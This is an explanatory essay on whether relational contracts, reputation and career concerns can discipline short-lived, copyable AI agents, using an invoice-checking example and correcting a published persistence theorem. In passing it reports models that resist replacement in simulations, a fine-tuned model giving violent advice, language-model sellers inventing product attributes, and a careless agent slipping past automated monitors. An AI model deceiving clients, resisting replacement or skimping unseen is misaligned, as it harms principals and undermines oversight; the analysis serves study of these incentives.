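# Relational contracts, reputation and career concerns for AI agents without a persistent identity

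## Why future dealings discipline an agent, and what an AI agent is

People often do careful work for others even when no court could make them do it. A consultant or a plumber takes care over a job because it may bring more business from the same client, a good reputation with other clients, or a better position. Economists study these incentives as relational contracts, reputation and career concerns. They all depend on the worker still being around when the reward arrives. AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, often fit that description poorly. Many run for a few minutes, keep no memory of the job and exist in thousands of identical copies. Firms are already giving these agents real work, but it is an open question whether the same incentives can work on them.

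### The principal-agent problem

A principal is a person or firm that delegates work to an agent and wants it done well. Problems arise when the agent knows or does things that the principal cannot easily observe and their interests differ. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this economic theory to AI. They distinguish adverse selection, where the agent hides information before the deal (the seller of a used car knows its faults), from moral hazard, where the agent hides actions after it (the employer cannot see how hard the employee works). Agency loss is their term for the difference between what the principal wanted and what it got.

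Their worked example is about a gold miner. If he works hard, he makes a find worth $2,000 with probability 2/3 and one worth $500 otherwise. If he shirks, these probabilities are reversed. Under a fixed wage he shirks, because hard work takes more effort and earns him nothing extra. The employer then pays the lowest possible wage and expects a profit of $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a $2,000 find is just enough to get the miner to work hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

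The bonus works because anyone can weigh gold. Much delegated work produces nothing that can be measured so easily. For example, a firm that receives several hundred supplier invoices a month might hire a bookkeeper to check them. A careful bookkeeper compares the quantities and prices on each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, and if the supplier's bank details changed last week, phones to ask why. A careless one approves any invoice whose total looks plausible. Because most invoices are correct, both approve nearly the same ones. An overpayment may come to light a year later or never, and a careful bookkeeper might have missed it too.

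A finance manager who goes through a batch with the bookkeeper may form a sound opinion of how careful the work was. Economists call such a result observable but not verifiable, because both parties can see it but neither could prove it in court. A bonus "for careful checking" is therefore only a promise, which the firm can break as easily as the bookkeeper can skimp on the work. A bonus for something countable, such as the number of errors flagged, pays the bookkeeper to flag harmless discrepancies.

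### One dealing and many

Suppose the firm and the bookkeeper deal only once. She gets the same fee whether or not she phones the supplier, so she has no self-interested reason to do it, and a firm that foresees this will pay little or keep the work in-house. If they expect to deal every month, the manager's opinion matters even though it can't be proved, because the manager can stop sending her invoices.

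How much that threat weighs depends on the discount factor, usually written δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that next period's payoff has in today's choice. The *effective* discount factor allows for impatience and also for the chance that the relationship ends. Someone who values next month's money at 99% of this month's, and who sees a 10% chance that the client disappears, has an effective discount factor of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The continuation value is what a party expects to gain from the relationship after today. For a contractor who gains 100 from a client in every later month:

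- if δ = 0.9, the continuation value is 90 + 81 + 72.9 + … = 900;
- if δ = 0.5, it is 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100.

A shortcut that saves the contractor 300 today but loses the client is worth taking at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0, every shortcut is worth taking. The 100 has to be a gain over what the contractor could earn elsewhere, because the threat of losing a client doesn't deter a contractor who can replace that client tomorrow.

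Future dealings can discipline present conduct in several ways. A relational contract is an agreement that no court enforces and that each side keeps because it values the future of the relationship. The agreement holds as long as neither side could gain more by cheating now than it would lose later. An agent's reputation is what others believe about it from its record, insofar as those beliefs affect how they deal with it, so an agent that cheats one client loses business with the next. Career concerns are an agent's incentive to work hard now because its present results shape beliefs about its ability, and therefore its later pay or assignments, even if nobody has promised it anything.

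Relational contracts, reputation and career concerns all need a bearer, a lasting entity that has a record and faces its consequences. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of markets in which AI agents trade, starts from the case where the bearer is missing. If no verified person or firm stands behind an agent's visible identity, whoever controls the agent may find it easy to drop that identity and create another, so the loss of a good name need not be permanent.

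They also need a record that informs later decisions. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes trust ratings for networks of AI agents, reasoning that once other agents remember outcomes, a bluff that would benefit an agent in a single encounter becomes a losing strategy in the long run.

The decision-maker, whoever or whatever picks today's action, must also value later payoffs. This last requirement is easy to overlook because a record is useful without it. If an agent is indifferent to the future, a firm can still use the agent's record to choose a better one next time, but the record gives the agent no reason to take more care.

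A human bookkeeper who skimps today is the same person whom the manager will recognise next month and who will want more work. An AI agent that skimps today may be unrecognisable next month, have no stake in getting more work, or both.

### What an AI agent consists of

Researchers have not settled what the word "agent" covers, though an agent's parts are easier to agree on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents, does not choose among the competing definitions. It uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not an independent will.

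An AI agent is built around a language model. The model's weights are numbers set in training by the developer, the company that trains the model. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and they are identical in every copy. They usually stay fixed during use, so an agent's work checking invoices, for example, does not change them. An instance is one run of the model on one task or conversation, and it ends when the run ends. Apart from the weights, an instance can draw only on its context window, the limited amount of text (instructions, documents, its own earlier steps) that the model can process at once.

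When the run ends, later instances cannot read the contents of the window unless some software has saved them. The software usually saves them in a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the weights that later instances can read. Other software starts the instances, gives them documents, connects them to tools such as email or the accounting system, and limits what they may do. The operator is the person or firm that runs this system and that others could hold to account for it. In the invoice case, the operator may be the firm itself, which is then also the principal, or an outside company that sells invoice checking as a service.

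Copying is the first feature of AI agents that has no human counterpart. The same weights can run in thousands of instances at once, and no instance has any memory of what the others are doing. "The agent that approved invoice 4,117" might mean a run that ended three weeks ago, a model now running in ten thousand other firms, or an account on the firm's own system. People disagree about which of these a record should attach to.

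Version changes are a separate problem because an operator or developer can put a new model behind an old name while keeping the same account and memory store. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* describes the complaint "it got worse overnight" as a failure that no current protocol between agents can detect, and proposes that any change of model should cancel the evidence gathered before it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) finds a similar gap in the classical reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks, which combine participants' ratings of one another into a general score. Those systems assume that each participant stays roughly the same, and they don't directly account for someone replacing its code.

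Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why hidden action remains a problem even though an operator can log every step a program takes. An agent that supervises others does not automatically see what they have read in their own context windows. Anyone with access can read a model's weights, but it is very hard to work out what computation they perform. An agent's explanation of a decision is typically reconstructed afterwards, and the principal usually does not see the reasoning that preceded the decision. Some of these obstacles are more practical than fundamental, since a firm could often obtain the logs but would then need time to read them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would need half their working week to read everything their agents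 produce.

### The forms in use in 2026

The simplest form of deployment is the one-off run. Someone in the accounts department gives a model an invoice and the matching purchase order, reads the answer and closes the window. In a swarm, software divides the month's invoices among, say, three hundred instances that work in parallel, then merges their results. A long-lived agent keeps an account and a memory store and works through a stream of tasks over weeks or longer, regardless of which instances carry them out. A firm could use the same model in any of these ways to process the same invoices.

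Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, names several long-lived agent products. Meta's Muse gives each user's agent a virtual machine, its own email address and graded permissions. OpenClaw runs a comparable assistant on the user's own computer. Manus carries out multi-step tasks from start to finish, and DeepSeek sells a desktop program that works on long tasks in the background. Su criticises these products for being set up like an employment relationship but lacking its consequences. The user sets the permissions once and buys a tier of service, and neither changes with the quality of the agent's work. Su therefore treats the effective discount factor as something an operator can design, through memory, length of service and continuity of the account. An operator can make later allocations depend on past work, but whether a model's behaviour responds to that is an empirical question.

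Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 on its own operations. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, counting both short and long runs. An automated monitor examines every action before it goes through, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A later automated check flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a human. Anthropic built these systems to catch threats. An invoice agent that never opened the delivery note would probably pass both, because approving an invoice is an ordinary, permitted act.

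### What effort can cost a machine

Economic models of delegation subtract a cost of effort from the worker's payoff. For the bookkeeper, this is tedium or a lost evening. It is not obvious that an AI agent has an equivalent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, point out that most humans dislike work but AI agents need not. Developers can "ostensibly" design an agent's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, so that the agent does not shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary.

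Hadfield and Koh qualify this with "ostensibly", and they expect agents to diverge from what people want, so an incentive problem remains. They reason by analogy with contracts. Just as a principal cannot write a contract that covers every case, a developer cannot write a reward that does. Trained systems optimise something, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to put security holes into code. The resulting model also advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin, which the original model did not do.

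For an AI agent, effort cost can mean any gap between the action its trained policy tends towards and the action the principal wants. The policy is the learned rule that leads from the contents of the context window to the next action. The economic argument doesn't require the agent to feel weariness or anything else, only that it would tend towards the less careful action without some further incentive. Suppose training rewarded answers that look complete and arrive after few steps. The invoice agent's policy then tends towards approving once the total looks right, and querying the supplier is the costly effort. Su models effort as a single hidden number between 0 and 1 whose cost rises with its square, and admits that this simplifies by combining the choices of which tool to use, how many times to retry, how much of the memory to consult and whether to ask the user.

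Computing costs are a separate issue, though they can lead to the same careless work. More checking uses more computation, which the operator pays for. An outside company that charges a flat fee per invoice saves money if it switches to a smaller model or cuts the number of steps. This is ordinary moral hazard in a human firm. Because the firm is identifiable and wants next year's contract, the familiar incentives apply to it, whatever one thinks about the model.

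Rauba and colleagues make the stronger claim that models can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation. Their evidence includes simulations in which a model learned that another was about to replace it. Such simulations are weak evidence of how often this happens in a back office, but the invoice problem arises even if a model has only a mild bias towards the quick answer. A greater difficulty for applying incentive theory here is that a model's preferences may not be stable. Hadfield and Koh cite one group of researchers who found that current models behave much as if they maximised expected utility, and another who dispute that the models have stable preferences. If an agent's preferences shift with the wording of the task, the gap between them and the principal's wishes shifts too, and it becomes hard to know how large a future reward would be enough to close it.

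## Relational contracts and the condition under which they hold

No court will enforce a relational contract, but if the parties' preferences are stable, economists can work out how much the future must matter to the parties for the contract to hold. The contract can depend on results that the parties could not prove to an outsider. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) add in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that it can also depend on results that would cost too much to specify in advance.

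Other economists say "self-enforcing" or "implicit" instead of "relational". *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (Bull, 1987) uses both words for an arrangement that rests on reputations inside the firm rather than in the wider labour market. Baker and colleagues avoid "implicit" because it makes the agreement sound vague, even though the parties often need to understand it very clearly.

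### Temptation against future surplus

Each month the bookkeeper works, both sides see how it went, and the firm then decides whether to pay the bonus it promised. If either side breaks its word, neither relies on the other's promises again, and from then on they deal as they would in a single encounter. (Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.)

Suppose the firm owes a bonus b. Refusing to pay saves b today. From next month on, though, the firm loses d every month, where d is the difference between its profit with the agreement and its profit without. Today's value of that loss is δd + δ²d + δ³d + …, which adds up to δ/(1−δ) × d, so the firm pays as long as b is no larger than this. The bookkeeper faces the same kind of choice if the agreement ever requires a payment from her, say a refund after a bad month. Adding the two conditions gives

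largest payment − smallest payment ≤ δ/(1−δ) × (joint surplus under the agreement − joint surplus under the best fallback)

where a refund counts as a negative payment. The left side is the two parties' combined temptation to cheat, and the right side is what they would jointly lose by it.

Baker and colleagues write 1/r in place of δ/(1−δ), where r is the interest rate per period and δ = 1/(1+r). They show that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because whenever it holds, some fixed fee divides the surplus so that neither side wants to cheat. They cite earlier work by MacLeod and Malcomson and by Levin for the reduction to a single inequality. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) also shows that the best contract can often stay the same from one period to the next, and that with hidden effort it needs only two levels of pay. An example is a standing offer of a bonus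 for a clean batch of invoices and nothing extra otherwise.

Suppose a month's batch without an overpayment is worth 60 to the firm. Careful checking costs the bookkeeper 10 and raises the chance of a clean batch from 0.4 to 0.9. On average, careful work produces 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 a month and careless work produces 0.4 × 60 = 24, so care adds 20.

Care raises her chance of earning the bonus by 0.5, so the bonus must be at least 20 to cover her cost of 10. The firm's temptation is then also 20, and the condition becomes 20 ≤ δ/(1−δ) × 20, which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

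This figure is correct only if the firm keeps the whole surplus. With a bonus of 20, a careful bookkeeper expects to receive 18 and spends 10, for a gain of 8. The firm can recover this by cutting her fixed fee by 8. If it can't, the relationship is worth only 12 a month to the firm, and δ must be at least 0.625. The higher figure probably suits an AI agent better when it has no company backing it, since a program without money cannot pay to be hired.

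For a firm that values next month's money at 95% of this month's, a threshold of 0.5 means that the relationship must continue each month with a probability of at least 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. With the higher threshold, the minimum is 0.66. Most human jobs have a much higher probability of continuing from one month to the next.

The surplus in the condition is always measured over the fallback. Baker and colleagues show that a mediocre alternative can make a better relational contract impossible, because the alternative is still available after one side has cheated. Suppose the firm could buy one-off checks elsewhere that leave it with 36 a month. The relationship is still better, at 44, but it now adds only 8, so the required δ rises to 20/28, or 0.71. In a market full of interchangeable AI agents, every firm has a fallback of this sort.

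It also matters who holds the finished work when payment is due. In Baker and colleagues' model, an employer who withholds a bonus still owns what the employee made. A customer who breaks a promise to an independent contractor still has to buy the goods, for at least what another buyer would pay. A drawback of the contractor's independence is that she may put effort into making the goods attractive to other buyers. An AI instance that checks invoices is at best in the employee's position, because its approvals are in the firm's accounting system before anyone has discussed payment. An outside company that sells invoice checking, by contrast, can hold back the results.

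### What a fresh instance does to the discount factor

The effective discount factor, δ, combines four things that usually go together in a human worker but can vary separately in software. Patience is the weight a decision-maker gives to a guaranteed payoff next month. Survival is the chance that the two parties will still be dealing with each other next month. Recognition is the chance that each can tell the other is the same party as before. Recall is the chance that a record of what happened still exists and somebody consults it. If each of these can fail afresh every month, and the parties start again on good terms after any failure, then δ is the product of the four.

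The product can be low even when each factor is fairly high. A patience of 0.95, survival of 0.9, recognition of 0.9 and recall of 0.7 multiply to 0.54, which barely passes the threshold of 0.5 and falls short of 0.625. If recognition and recall have to work only once, after which the record is permanent, the same four values make the threatened loss worth 3.7 months of surplus instead of 1.2.

If the firm instead gives every batch to a fresh instance, the run ends with the batch, so the instance's chance of survival is zero and so is the product. Something that outlasts the run, such as an operator's account, would have to take the instance's place in the calculation. The firm can recognise an account much more easily than a run, because any two runs of the same weights look alike unless the operator labels them.

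The firm may keep a thorough log of what earlier instances did, which lets it respond to bad work. But an instance has no record of what the firm did unless a memory store supplies one, and without one it cannot withhold effort from a firm that cheated its predecessors.

Patience is harder to classify. Starting a new instance doesn't change the weights, so a model that acted as though later payoffs mattered would presumably do so in every instance. Only experiments can settle whether any model acts as though events after its own run matter.

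All four factors can be as high for an outside company that runs the agent as for any other supplier, even if no instance of the agent lasts longer than a minute.

### A known last month

Suppose the firm and the bookkeeper know they will work together for exactly twelve months. In month twelve the firm has no future business to lose, so it will withhold the bonus. The bookkeeper foresees this and works carelessly. Month twelve will go badly whatever happens in month eleven, so the firm has nothing to lose by withholding the bonus in month eleven either, and she works carelessly then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Game theorists call this unravelling, and it happens however patient the two sides are.

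A relational contract unravels when the parties know the date their relationship will end. Baker and colleagues point out that the "infinitely" repeated games in this literature can equally describe relationships that end at a random time. A relationship that ends with a probability of 1/12 each month lasts twelve months on average, but there is always an 11/12 chance of another month. With patience of 0.95, δ is 0.95 × 11/12, or 0.87, which is well above what the contract needs.

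One long run, then, does not by itself give an AI agent a useful future. An instance that works through 300 invoices in one session deals with the firm 300 times, but if it can see the length of the queue, the argument applies to it as it does to the bookkeeper. An announced date for replacing the model would do the same to a long-lived agent. (This supposes that the agent reasons backwards as the theory requires, which people often don't.)

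Benoit and Krishna worked out an exception in 1985. It arises when the single encounter has several equilibria (outcomes from which neither side would want to depart alone) and some are better than others. The parties can then choose between them at the end to reward or punish earlier behavior.

For example, suppose the firm and the bookkeeper must hand over the files after the last batch. They can use a full procedure or a short one, and the handover fails if they choose differently. The full procedure is worth 30 to the firm and the short one 5, while the bookkeeper is content with either. Matching on either procedure is an equilibrium, so the two can agree to use the full one if the firm has paid every bonus and the short one if it hasn't. Withholding the last bonus would save the firm 20 now but cost it 25 a month later, which is 23.75 in today's terms, so the firm pays the bonus. A plain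 batch of invoices offers no such choice, because its only equilibrium is careless work and no bonus.

### Whose future has to matter

The δ in the invoice calculation is the firm's, because the firm's promise is the one that needs enforcing. The bookkeeper works before the firm pays, so when she decides how carefully to work, she compares 10 of effort with 10 of extra expected bonus, both in the same month.

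The outcome changes if the firm pays a fixed fee in advance and relies on the threat of replacing her after any month with an overpayment. A careful bookkeeper keeps the job nine months in ten, and a careless one four in ten. If the fee leaves her a surplus of R in each month of careful work, the job is worth R/(1 − 0.9δ) to her. Carelessness saves her 10 now but adds 0.5 to the chance that she loses the job, and with it that value, from next month on. Care is therefore worthwhile only if R is at least 20/δ − 18. This minimum is about 4 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.5 it is 22, which is more than the 20 that care adds, so the firm would rather accept careless work. At δ = 0 no fee is high enough to make care worthwhile for her.

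Arrangements that depend on the agent's future therefore tend to give the agent better terms later. Ray, in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can walk away from it. Every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches a stage that gives the agent the best terms available in any such sequence. Su proposes a version for AI agents, a "tenure reserve" of computing credits that the operator releases only after a minimum number of performance reviews. An agent that runs only once never receives these later terms.

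For short-lived agents, the more promising arrangement is for a long-lived principal to pay after the work is done. No agent has to last longer than a month. The firm can hire a different one each month, as long as each new agent can see whether the firm paid the earlier ones. If the firm has ever withheld a bonus it owed, the next agent expects no bonus and works carelessly, because that is its best response and not out of revenge. The firm therefore compares the 20 it could keep today by not paying with 12 a month for as long as it goes on hiring, which is worth 19 × 12 = 228 at δ = 0.95. The reputations inside the firm that Bull describes are close to this arrangement.

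For this to work, the new agent has to see how the firm treated the others. A new employee can ask colleagues, but a new instance relies on what the operator puts in its context window. If the operator is also the principal, it has a reason to hide an unpaid bonus, and it can leave the bonus out of the history or report a payment it never made. An agent that understood this would give a favourable history no weight.

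If all later agents learn of a broken promise with probability q, the firm keeps its word when 20 ≤ q × 228, so a q of only about 9% is enough. If the firm completely controls the history, q is zero, and no amount of patience will make it keep its word. An outside record that the firm can't edit would then have to raise q to about 9%.

The agent also has to know whether the firm owed the bonus. The standard condition assumes that both sides see the result, but an instance that approved a batch doesn't see the overpayment that surfaces later. *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation* (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, 2024) studies the case where only the principal sees how the work turned out. An unpaid bonus may then mean either a bad result or a dishonest principal. In earlier models, the parties sometimes end the relationship after an unpaid bonus, just often enough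 that the principal gains nothing by lying. In the invoice example, with δ at 0.95 and an agent that looks no further than today's bonus, they would have to end it after about 10.5% of unpaid bonuses. Careful work fails one month in ten, so about 1% of honest relationships would end every month.

Bhaskar and colleagues object that this is also fragile. The principal has to be exactly indifferent between paying and not paying, so the smallest private shock to its prospects makes it prefer one or the other, and the bonus no longer depends on the work. They propose that both sides report simultaneously, the principal on the result and the agent on its effort, with a small penalty if the reports don't match. The agent must also shirk occasionally, which a firm seems unlikely to build into its invoice software deliberately. If the agent never shirked, the principal's observation would carry no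 information about what the agent will report.

A principal that will be around for a long time may still not expect a particular relationship to last. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2012) models a principal whose outside option is hidden from the agent. A principal with a good alternative wants to look committed, promise large bonuses, collect the effort and then not pay. Its contract offer cannot fully reveal whether it is committed, because any offer that signalled commitment would appeal even more to an uncommitted principal. Halac cites First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary year-end bonuses, and IBM, which gave up an unwritten policy of no layoffs in the 1990s. A firm that runs AI agents usually knows whether it plans to switch to another model next month, but the agent knows only if the firm has told it.

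### Su's theorem on persistence

Su's proposal that operators design the discount factor rests on a theorem from a single-author preprint of November 2026, in which the agent's future is supposed to do the work. The principal pays a bonus w for each verified success and checks a result with probability s. High effort succeeds with probability p_H and costs c_H, and low effort succeeds with probability p_L and costs c_L. The agent's expected payoffs per period are u_H = w·s·p_H − c_H and u_L = w·s·p_L − c_L. If a check reveals a failure, the principal withdraws the bonus for ever. Su's theorem is that high effort is rational if and only if

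δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L

or at any δ if the right side is negative.

The proof in the appendix compares receiving u_H in every period forever with receiving u_L once and nothing afterwards. This assumes that an agent always loses its bonus if it shirks and never loses it if it works hard. Neither assumption follows from the contract Su describes, in which the trigger is a verified failure. In the invoice example, careless work still succeeds 40% of the time, and careful work fails 10% of the time.

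Putting chance back in changes the threshold. An agent that always works hard has a verified failure with probability f = s(1 − p_H) in each period, so its position is worth V = u_H/(1 − δ(1 − f)). Shirking once gains g = u_L − u_H today and adds s(p_H − p_L) to the chance of losing V from the next period on. For g above zero, high effort is rational when g ≤ δ·s·(p_H − p_L)·V, which rearranges to

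δ ≥ g / [s(p_H − p_L)·u_H + (1 − f)·g].

In the invoice example, with a bonus of 30 and checks on half the batches, Su's formula gives a threshold of 0.42, and the corrected one gives 0.77. With a bonus of 24, Su's formula gives 0.83, but the corrected threshold is exactly 1, so no agent that discounts the future at all would work carefully. In both cases, an operator who designed an agent's memory and tenure to meet Su's threshold would fall short of the corrected one.

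The correction also weakens Su's conclusion that a principal who can't verify much can compensate by committing to a long relationship. In Su's formula the bonus and the checking rate appear only as a product, so a bonus of 30 with half the batches checked and a bonus of 150 with a tenth of them checked both give a threshold of 0.42. With chance failures included, the thresholds are 0.77 and 0.94, and the threshold approaches 1 as checks become rarer. A longer relationship increases what the agent loses from a failure only if someone discovers it.

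Su also says that a stateless agent cannot sustain high effort "no matter how large the bonus" when checks are imperfect or effort is costly. This conflicts with the theorem's one-period condition, w·s·(p_H − p_L) ≥ c_H − c_L, under which the threshold is zero. A bonus of 40 satisfies this condition when half the batches are checked. Su's reason is that the bonus comes after the work, when the agent has no future. If so, the bonus is worth nothing to a one-run agent even with perfect checking, and Su's equations shouldn't include it in that agent's payoff.

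Su's simulation doesn't support the theorem. Removing tenure changed the value delivered per unit of resources by only 0.1%. Su explains that the simulated bonuses were already large enough to satisfy the one-period condition, which made continuity unnecessary. In a further comparison, tenure raised average effort by 2.2% with verification switched off and by 4.8% with it on, although continuity should matter more when checks are weak. Su acknowledges that this is a boundary case rather than support, and names a test with weak checks and small bonuses as the most important follow-up. Such a test would still show only how simulated agents behave when their designer has built the discount factor into them.

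### When checking can replace a shared future

The one-period condition shows when verification can replace a continuing relationship. In the invoice example, the bonus has to be at least 20/s, where s is the share of batches the firm checks. That is 20 if the firm checks every batch, 40 if it checks half and 200 if it checks one in ten. A risk-neutral agent's expected pay is 18 a month in every case. In a separate result, Su caps the bonus at what the task is worth. With a cap of 60, the firm has to check at least a third of the batches.

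The agreement also needs a way to ensure that the firm pays. If only the firm sees the outcome of a check, the bonus is still a promise, and the firm must stand to lose enough in the future by breaking it. If an outsider can confirm the outcome, a court can enforce the bonus, or the firm can deposit the money beforehand with a third party that releases it when the check succeeds. Su's design includes an escrow for bonuses. Neither side then has to expect future dealings with the other, but the payment, or whatever stands in for it, still has to affect the decisions of the model that does the work.

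Delays in detecting misconduct limit relational contracts more than the algebra suggests. Anyone can check within seconds whether an invoice matches its purchase order, but a fraudulent change of bank details may take a year to surface. By then the agent's run has long ended, and only the operator is still around to answer for it. A firm can shorten the delay by planting a few false invoices among the real ones and seeing whether the agent queries them, though this tests only for frauds the firm has thought of.

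After paying the expected bonus of 18, the firm gains 12 a month from careful work, and it must pay for checks out of that gain. If it checks one batch in three and pays the full 60 for each verified success, it can afford up to 36 per check. If a proper check costs more, the firm can settle for careless work or hire a supplier that expects to be in business next month.

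## Reputation and the cost of a new name

A firm choosing an AI agent as a supplier will probably ask the agent's other clients first. Their reports can guide the firm's choice even if the agent has no memory and no motives, but only some agents will work more carefully because clients report on them.

### Choosing an agent and disciplining it

Suppose a new client thinks an invoice agent is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.9 chance of a clean batch, or careless, with a 0.4 chance. Each clean batch multiplies the odds that the agent is careful by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each bad batch divides them by 6. After five clean batches in a row, the odds are about 58 to 1. The agent needn't know that the client is tracking its record, and the client could judge a brand of battery the same way. But the record helps predict the next batch only if that batch comes from the same source as the last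 five.

For many of the errors that AI agents make, a reputation can only give clients information. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* uses the term "confident-wrong" for a fluent, well-formed answer that is false and shows no sign of doubt. An agent that makes such an error isn't cheating, so a threat to its reputation would not correct the error. Clients can still use its record to choose a more reliable agent. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. Ratings that led clients to agents with 95% reliability would raise that to about 86%.

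For reputation to discipline behavior, the decision-maker must also value later business. A footnote in Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) separates this role from reputation's role as information, setting aside reputations as signals of skill to study them as motivators. *How online misinformation works* (2025) separates two assumptions behind trust in a speaker: listeners can track the speaker's record, and the speaker wants to preserve a good one. Anonymity undermines both. If an AI agent runs on a registered account but has no memory, the first assumption may hold and the second may fail.

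*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in a simulated marketplace. Language models write the product listings and, under competitive pressure, invent attributes at rates of 63–80% even when told to be honest. The platform receives only complaints, with no information about which claims are true, and lowers a seller's rating when complaints exceed the number an honest seller would attract by mistake. Low-rated sellers then reach fewer buyers, which protects buyers even if the model keeps lying. To change the listings themselves, the researchers added software that responds to a fall in the rating by putting a note in the model's context telling it to watch its reputation and sales. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt alone did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

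### Imitating a reliable agent

If the decision-maker does value later business, concern for its reputation can keep it honest even when everyone knows the date of the last job. The unravelling argument depends on clients being certain that the agent is self-interested. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that the argument can fail if clients have even a slight doubt. They studied a chain store that fights early competitors to scare off later ones, but the same reasoning applies to honest work.

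Suppose an agent will meet 100 clients in turn, and each sees its full record before deciding whether to hire it. Honest work brings the agent 10 and the client 20. Cheating brings the agent 50 and the client a loss of 20, so a client hires if the chance of honest work is at least one half. The agent doesn't discount the future. Clients believe there is a 1% chance that the agent is a reliable type that never cheats and a 99% chance that it is self-interested.

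A self-interested agent will cheat the last client, so that client hires only if the record has raised the probability that the agent is reliable to at least 50%. With the second-to-last client, the agent can cheat, which earns 50 but reveals its type, or work honestly, which earns 10 and leaves a chance to cheat the last client for 50. If it always worked honestly, a clean record would not change the last client's belief, and the last client would not hire. In equilibrium, the agent cheats just often enough that a clean record raises that belief to exactly 50%. The last client then hires with probability 0.8, which makes the agent indifferent between cheating and working honestly because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50.

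Repeating this step backwards gives a threshold for each client. With k clients left, a client hires if the chance that the agent is the reliable type is at least 0.5 to the power k. For k = 7 this is 0.8%, which is below the 1% chance that clients assumed at the start. The self-interested agent therefore serves the first 93 clients honestly and cheats with some probability from the 94th on.

This end phase lasts seven jobs whether the agent has 100 clients or 1,000. If it has six or fewer potential clients, none of them hires it, so an AI agent whose name lasts for six jobs gains nothing from imitating a reliable one. While the imitation lasts, the record also does little to help clients tell the two types apart. After 93 honest jobs, clients still put the chance of a reliable type at 1%, because both types would have done the same.

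Fudenberg and Levine derived a general bound in 1989 for relationships with no fixed end. Clients must learn how the agent behaves even when they distrust it, so suppose a wary client gives it a small job, worth 2 to the agent, instead of the full job, worth 10. A client is wary only if it puts the chance of honest work below one half. If the agent then works honestly, clients' belief that it is the reliable type at least doubles. If that belief starts at 1%, honest work on six small jobs raises it above 50%, and no client then has grounds to be wary.

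An agent that always works honestly therefore meets at most six wary clients, and no equilibrium can give it less than this policy would earn. At worst those six come first, and its average earnings per period are

2 × (1 − δ⁶) + 10 × δ⁶.

This is 9.5 at δ = 0.99, 6.3 at δ = 0.9 and 2.1 at δ = 0.5. The bound concerns what a patient agent can secure, but some mixture of honesty and cheating may earn the agent more.

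Clients in these examples see what the agent did, but an invoice client sees only whether the batch turned out clean, which depends partly on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that under this kind of noise a self-interested agent cannot pass for a reliable one forever. A long enough record exposes any lasting difference in quality, so to stay undetected the agent would have to work almost exactly as a reliable one does. But clients who expect such work put a bad batch down to luck, so a careless month does almost no harm to the agent's reputation. The agent then has no reason to keep up the effort, and clients can eventually tell its type from its record. This is compatible with a version of the payoff bound, because a patient agent may earn a great deal before clients find out.

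The result assumes that the agent's type is fixed. If clients think a different agent may have taken over unnoticed, they give old evidence less weight, and the agent has to keep proving itself. Changing the model behind an AI agent's name has this effect. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes cancelling old evidence at each change. Besides helping to keep the rating accurate, this might also help to maintain the agent's incentive to prove itself.

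### Starting again under a new name

A bad record deters cheating only if it stays with whoever earned it. Suppose honest work under an established name earns 10 a period, cheating earns 50 once and ruins the name, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Honest work forever is worth 100, so an agent that could never return after cheating would stay honest rather than take the 50. If it can return next period under a new name that clients trust equally, cheating once and then working honestly is worth 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 140, and cheating every period under a new name each time is worth 500.

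Clients can respond by refusing to pay newcomers for their first n periods. Cheating once is then worth 50 + 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ × 100, which is 103 for five unpaid periods and 98 for six, so it takes six to stop cheating. Honest newcomers also go unpaid for those six periods, so entering the market is now worth only 53 to them.

Even an unpaid period deters cheating only if the future earnings from honesty are worth more than the proceeds of cheating. At δ = 0.8, earning 10 a period for ever is worth exactly 50, which is no more than the proceeds of cheating, so no unpaid period is long enough to make honesty the better choice.

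Friedman and Resnick prove that no convention can spare honest newcomers, at least in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. In their model, players meet at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 and leaves the partner with −1, and if both cheat, both get 0. After each round, a fraction α of players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change names free of charge.

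If names were fixed, players could punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When players can change names freely, full cooperation is still possible in theory if everyone cooperates until any player cheats and nobody cooperates after that. But a single mistake, such as a mistyped key, would then end all cooperation, and in a large population someone makes a mistake in almost every round.

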